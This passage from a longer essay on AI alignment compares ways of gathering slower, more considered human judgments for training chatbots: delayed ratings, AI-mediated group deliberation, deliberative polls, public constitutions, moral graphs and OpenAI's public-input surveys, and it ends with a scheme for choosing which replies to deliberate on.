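Some outcomes that a rater needs to know about only become clear later. Liang and colleagues simulated those outcomes for their hindsight ratings, while Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues (2026) waited for real ones in *Stayin' Aligned Over Time*. They built a browser extension that prompts users to rate a chatbot conversation when it ends, and again if they later open an email on the same topic that shares enough words with the conversation.

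Eight people took part for two weeks. They rated 71 of the 182 recorded conversations twice, an average of 44 hours apart. Trust ratings changed for 40 conversations and fell for 32 of them. All 29 changes in clarity were downward, and all 15 changes in harmfulness were towards more harm. One participant had relied on the chatbot when confidently telling colleagues about a workplace policy, then learned from one of them that the policy no longer applied.

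The figures are suggestive at best. Of the five qualities the researchers tested, only trust showed a statistically significant fall (p = 0.045). The 29 downward changes in clarity probably came from a handful of people, because independent changes would have given a far smaller p-value than the 0.068 the paper reports. Nobody re-rated conversations without a triggering email, so some of the changes may reflect ordinary instability in the ratings. An email about hotels also doesn't prove that the user followed the chatbot's advice on hotels.

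Participants earned between $40 and $100 for their ratings and a daily diary, or roughly $4.50 to $11 for each pair of ratings. About 69% of the conversations were about homework, and few were about relationships, where moral advice is more common.

Another weakness of delayed ratings is that the person who asked for moral advice is often not the one who bears the consequences. A daughter who followed advice to disable her father's car might rate it highly two days later because he has stopped driving, but nobody would collect a rating from her father.

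### Groups with an AI mediator

Discussion can bring in points of view that a rater would not think of alone. It also lets people influence each other for bad reasons, which may explain the Japanese students' shift after their group discussion. In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024) at Google DeepMind describe a system meant to keep the exchange of views but remove the face-to-face pressure. They call it the Habermas Machine, after the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas.

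Participants in small groups each write an opinion on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. A language model drafts several statements that might express the group's common ground. A second model predicts how each member would rank the drafts, and a voting rule uses the predicted rankings to pick a winner. Members write critiques of the winning statement, the system produces revised versions, and the members choose between them.

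In experiments with 5,734 people in Britain, participants preferred the AI's statements to those of a human mediator 56% of the time. Agreement within groups rose by about 8 percentage points on average after the exchange. The team found a similar convergence in an online citizens' assembly with a demographically representative sample. Participants stated their positions before and after, so the experiments compare earlier judgments with later ones, though on questions of public policy rather than chatbot replies.

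For training, a developer could use the final statement as a guideline, or the members' later positions as deliberated labels, but it would first need to know why the members converged. The system selects statements that it predicts people will endorse, much as RLHF favors responses that a reward model predicts raters will like. A vague statement can do well because members with opposite views can each read their own into it. For example, people who disagree about the father's car might all endorse "Families should balance safety and respect."

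The written criticisms provide some protection against a mediator that steers the group towards its own view. An analysis of the wording also suggested that revised statements took account of dissenters as well as the majority. But the mediator doesn't check facts, so a group can agree on a mistake. Google DeepMind later released code and data that would let others test the risk of steering directly, for example by giving some groups a mediator instructed to favour one side.

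### Deliberative polls

*Deliberative polling*, which the political scientist James Fishkin developed, is much more expensive. Organizers survey a random sample of the public and send them balanced briefing material. Participants discuss the issues in small groups with a moderator, question experts with opposing views, and answer the same survey again. They don't have to reach a consensus, and their final answers are confidential.

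For *America in One Room* in 2019, organizers brought more than 500 registered voters together for a long weekend, while a control group answered the surveys without attending. Some opinions changed sharply. Among Republicans, support for requiring undocumented immigrants to return home before applying to live in the country legally fell from nearly 80% to about 40%. No study of individual raters working alone has reported a shift that large. But the weekend combined information, discussion and contact with people from the other party, and the design can't separate their effects.

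Meta has used the method for AI. In 2023 it worked with Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab on an online forum about chatbots, with 1,545 people from Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States. After deliberating, majorities in each country accepted chatbots that behave like humans, as long as users know what they are talking to. People in five other countries discussed AI agents in another forum in 2024. These polls produce opinions about policy, so a developer still has to decide how they apply to particular responses, such as whether a chatbot should tell a grieving daughter that it is sorry.

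Critics doubt that discussion improves opinions. In a 2005 experiment in Colorado, David Schkade, Cass Sunstein and Reid Hastie had people from a liberal town and a conservative one discuss political questions in separate groups. Discussion made the liberals more liberal and the conservatives more conservative, and it made opinions within each group more alike. Lynn Sanders argued in *Against Deliberation* (1997) that discussion also favours people who already have status and know how to sound reasonable.

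Deliberative polls address part of this problem. Random assignment mixes people with different views, moderators draw out quiet members, and a confidential survey removes some of the pressure to conform. Robert Luskin, Fishkin and colleagues examined 21 such polls and found little sign that groups routinely became uniform, grew more extreme or followed their more privileged members. Fishkin has a stake in the method, and the result applies to carefully moderated events. A developer who puts four contractors in a chat room and asks for one agreed label has none of these safeguards. Asking each contractor for a private label after the discussion would remove some of the pressure to conform at almost no cost.

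### Principles in place of ratings

Slow judgment takes less time per response when people settle a principle once and then apply it to thousands of responses. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth and colleagues, 2024) describes how Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, asked about 1,000 Americans which rules a chatbot should follow. Participants used Polis, a website where people propose statements and vote on one another's. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The researchers turned the statements with broad support into a constitution for Anthropic's Constitutional AI method. About half of its ideas overlapped with those in Anthropic's own version.

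A model trained on the public constitution did as well on tests of language and mathematics as one trained on Anthropic's, and people found the two about equally helpful and harmless. The public model showed less social bias on a standard test. These results don't show whether the principles were well considered. Participants can't discuss statements on Polis, and the average participant voted on about 34 of them, so the votes were quick ratings. Anthropic later used one of the project's principles, on respect for disability rights, for its Claude 3 models. The much longer constitution it published in January 2026 gives reasons for its guidance, but the company wrote it itself, with comments from outside experts.

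*Moral graph elicitation* requires more from each person. Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024), in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, had a chatbot interview 500 Americans about how an AI should answer difficult questions, including one from a Christian girl considering an abortion. The chatbot asked what each person would pay attention to in such a choice and summarized the answer as a "values card". Participants then read short stories about people who moved from one value to another and said whether each person had become wiser. Their votes form a graph with arrows pointing towards the values participants judged wiser.

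In the survey, 89% of participants said the process represented them well, and a similar share thought the graph was fair even if their own value did not come out on top. Values from people with relevant experience, such as women who had sought advice about abortion, often rose to the top, although nobody had designated them as experts. The chatbot helps everyone put a value into words, which eases some of the worry that articulate people have an advantage, but it also influences what people say. The vote on whether someone became wiser is itself a brief reaction to a story that a language model wrote. Repeating the interviews with a different model would be a simple way to check whether the choice of model affects which values win.

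The study did not train a model on the graph. The Meaning Alignment Institute, which ran the study, has since extended the idea from chatbots to institutions in *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025), written with outside researchers.

### OpenAI's public input

OpenAI collects both ratings and principles. Its *Collective alignment* (2025) reported on a survey of about 1,000 people in 19 countries, which followed pilot studies with around 1,000 people. Each participant reviewed between five and twenty prompts on sensitive subjects. For every prompt, they ranked four responses, explained the ranking, and scored ready-made criteria for a good answer. They could also write their own criteria.

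A reasoning model also ranked the responses according to the Model Spec, OpenAI's public document on how its models should behave. People agreed with its rankings about 80% of the time. The disagreements clustered around political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience. In response, OpenAI changed some wording and principles and declined other changes. It did not ask participants whether the proposed changes matched what they meant.

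OpenAI acknowledges that these weren't deliberated judgments. Participants judged each difference in isolation, for instance ranking erotic content without having to consider children's safety, and the company concluded that better methods would need more context and more time for deliberation. In March 2026, it said in *Our approach to the Model Spec* that it was investing in this kind of public feedback.

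*CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) turned the criteria into a dataset covering 986 prompts. A short version keeps up to four popular and compatible criteria for each prompt. The researchers tested these criteria by having 982 people rank new responses to 140 of the prompts. The response that met the criteria better won a little over 60% of individual comparisons, and the criteria matched the crowd's combined ranking on about three-quarters of pairs. This is useful evidence that written criteria capture something about people's preferences. But the test again uses ordinary rankings as the standard, so it can't show whether the criteria are closer to considered judgments than the rankings are.

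The shortening can also remove the moral disagreement that a developer most needs to see. In one prompt, a manager wanted to avoid hiring women without being sued. Participants favoured both a clear moral objection to discrimination and a neutral tone that did not scold. The short version includes neither criterion. Its instructions are to warn about legal risks, challenge stereotypes, mention the business advantages of women leaders and not encourage men-only advertisements.

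Even a criterion that survives can be interpreted in different ways. In one example, a parent wanted to talk to a child about the family's beliefs about being gay, and one criterion was to affirm that same-sex relationships are as legitimate as heterosexual ones. A response that offered the line "In our family, we believe ____" and left the parent to fill in the blank counted as meeting it. Many of the people who supported the criterion might disagree that it did. To find out, someone would have to show them the response and ask, so the developer would again need judgments of particular answers.

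### Choosing which items to judge slowly

A developer can't hold a discussion about every reply. Three signs can help it choose which ones to discuss: quick raters disagree with one another, the same rater changes her answer, or a mistake would do serious harm. These made-up cases show why it needs all three.

| Reply | Do raters disagree? | Do raters change their answers? | Stakes | Sensible next step |
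|---|---|---|---|---|
| A greeting in reply to "Hello" | Yes, in their scores | Often | Low | Ask only whether it is acceptable |
| A blunt draft of a complaint to a plumber | Yes | Rarely | Low | Record the split |
| Advice on secretly disabling a father's car | Yes | Sometimes | High | Discussion, then private labels |
| A comforting falsehood about a father's stroke | No | Rarely | High | Check the facts, then rate again |

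Using disagreement and instability together to choose items for deliberation would waste time on the greeting. It would also miss the falsehood about the stroke, because every rater consistently makes the same mistake.

To decide which items need slower judgments first, a developer can multiply the chance that deliberation would change a label by the harm of leaving it wrong. Suppose deliberation would change 36% of labels on contested questions of tone and 8% on replies about illness and death, and that errors on the replies about illness and death do ten times the harm. The priorities are then 0.36 × 1 = 0.36 and 0.08 × 10 = 0.8, so the replies about illness and death come first, even though raters seldom disagree about them. An audit that estimates an overall error rate, by contrast, doesn't take harm into account when sampling. Choosing ten times rather than three is itself a moral judgment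 that deserves deliberation.

The procedure should depend on why a rating is in doubt. If raters lack a fact, they need time to look it up, or a chance to rate the reply later, once the outcome is known. If they are overlooking someone's interests, as they might overlook the father's, a discussion with older drivers may help more than another twenty minutes alone. If careful raters keep splitting the same way over many similar replies, more labels won't settle the question, and the developer probably needs a public rule for how its chatbot handles such disagreements.
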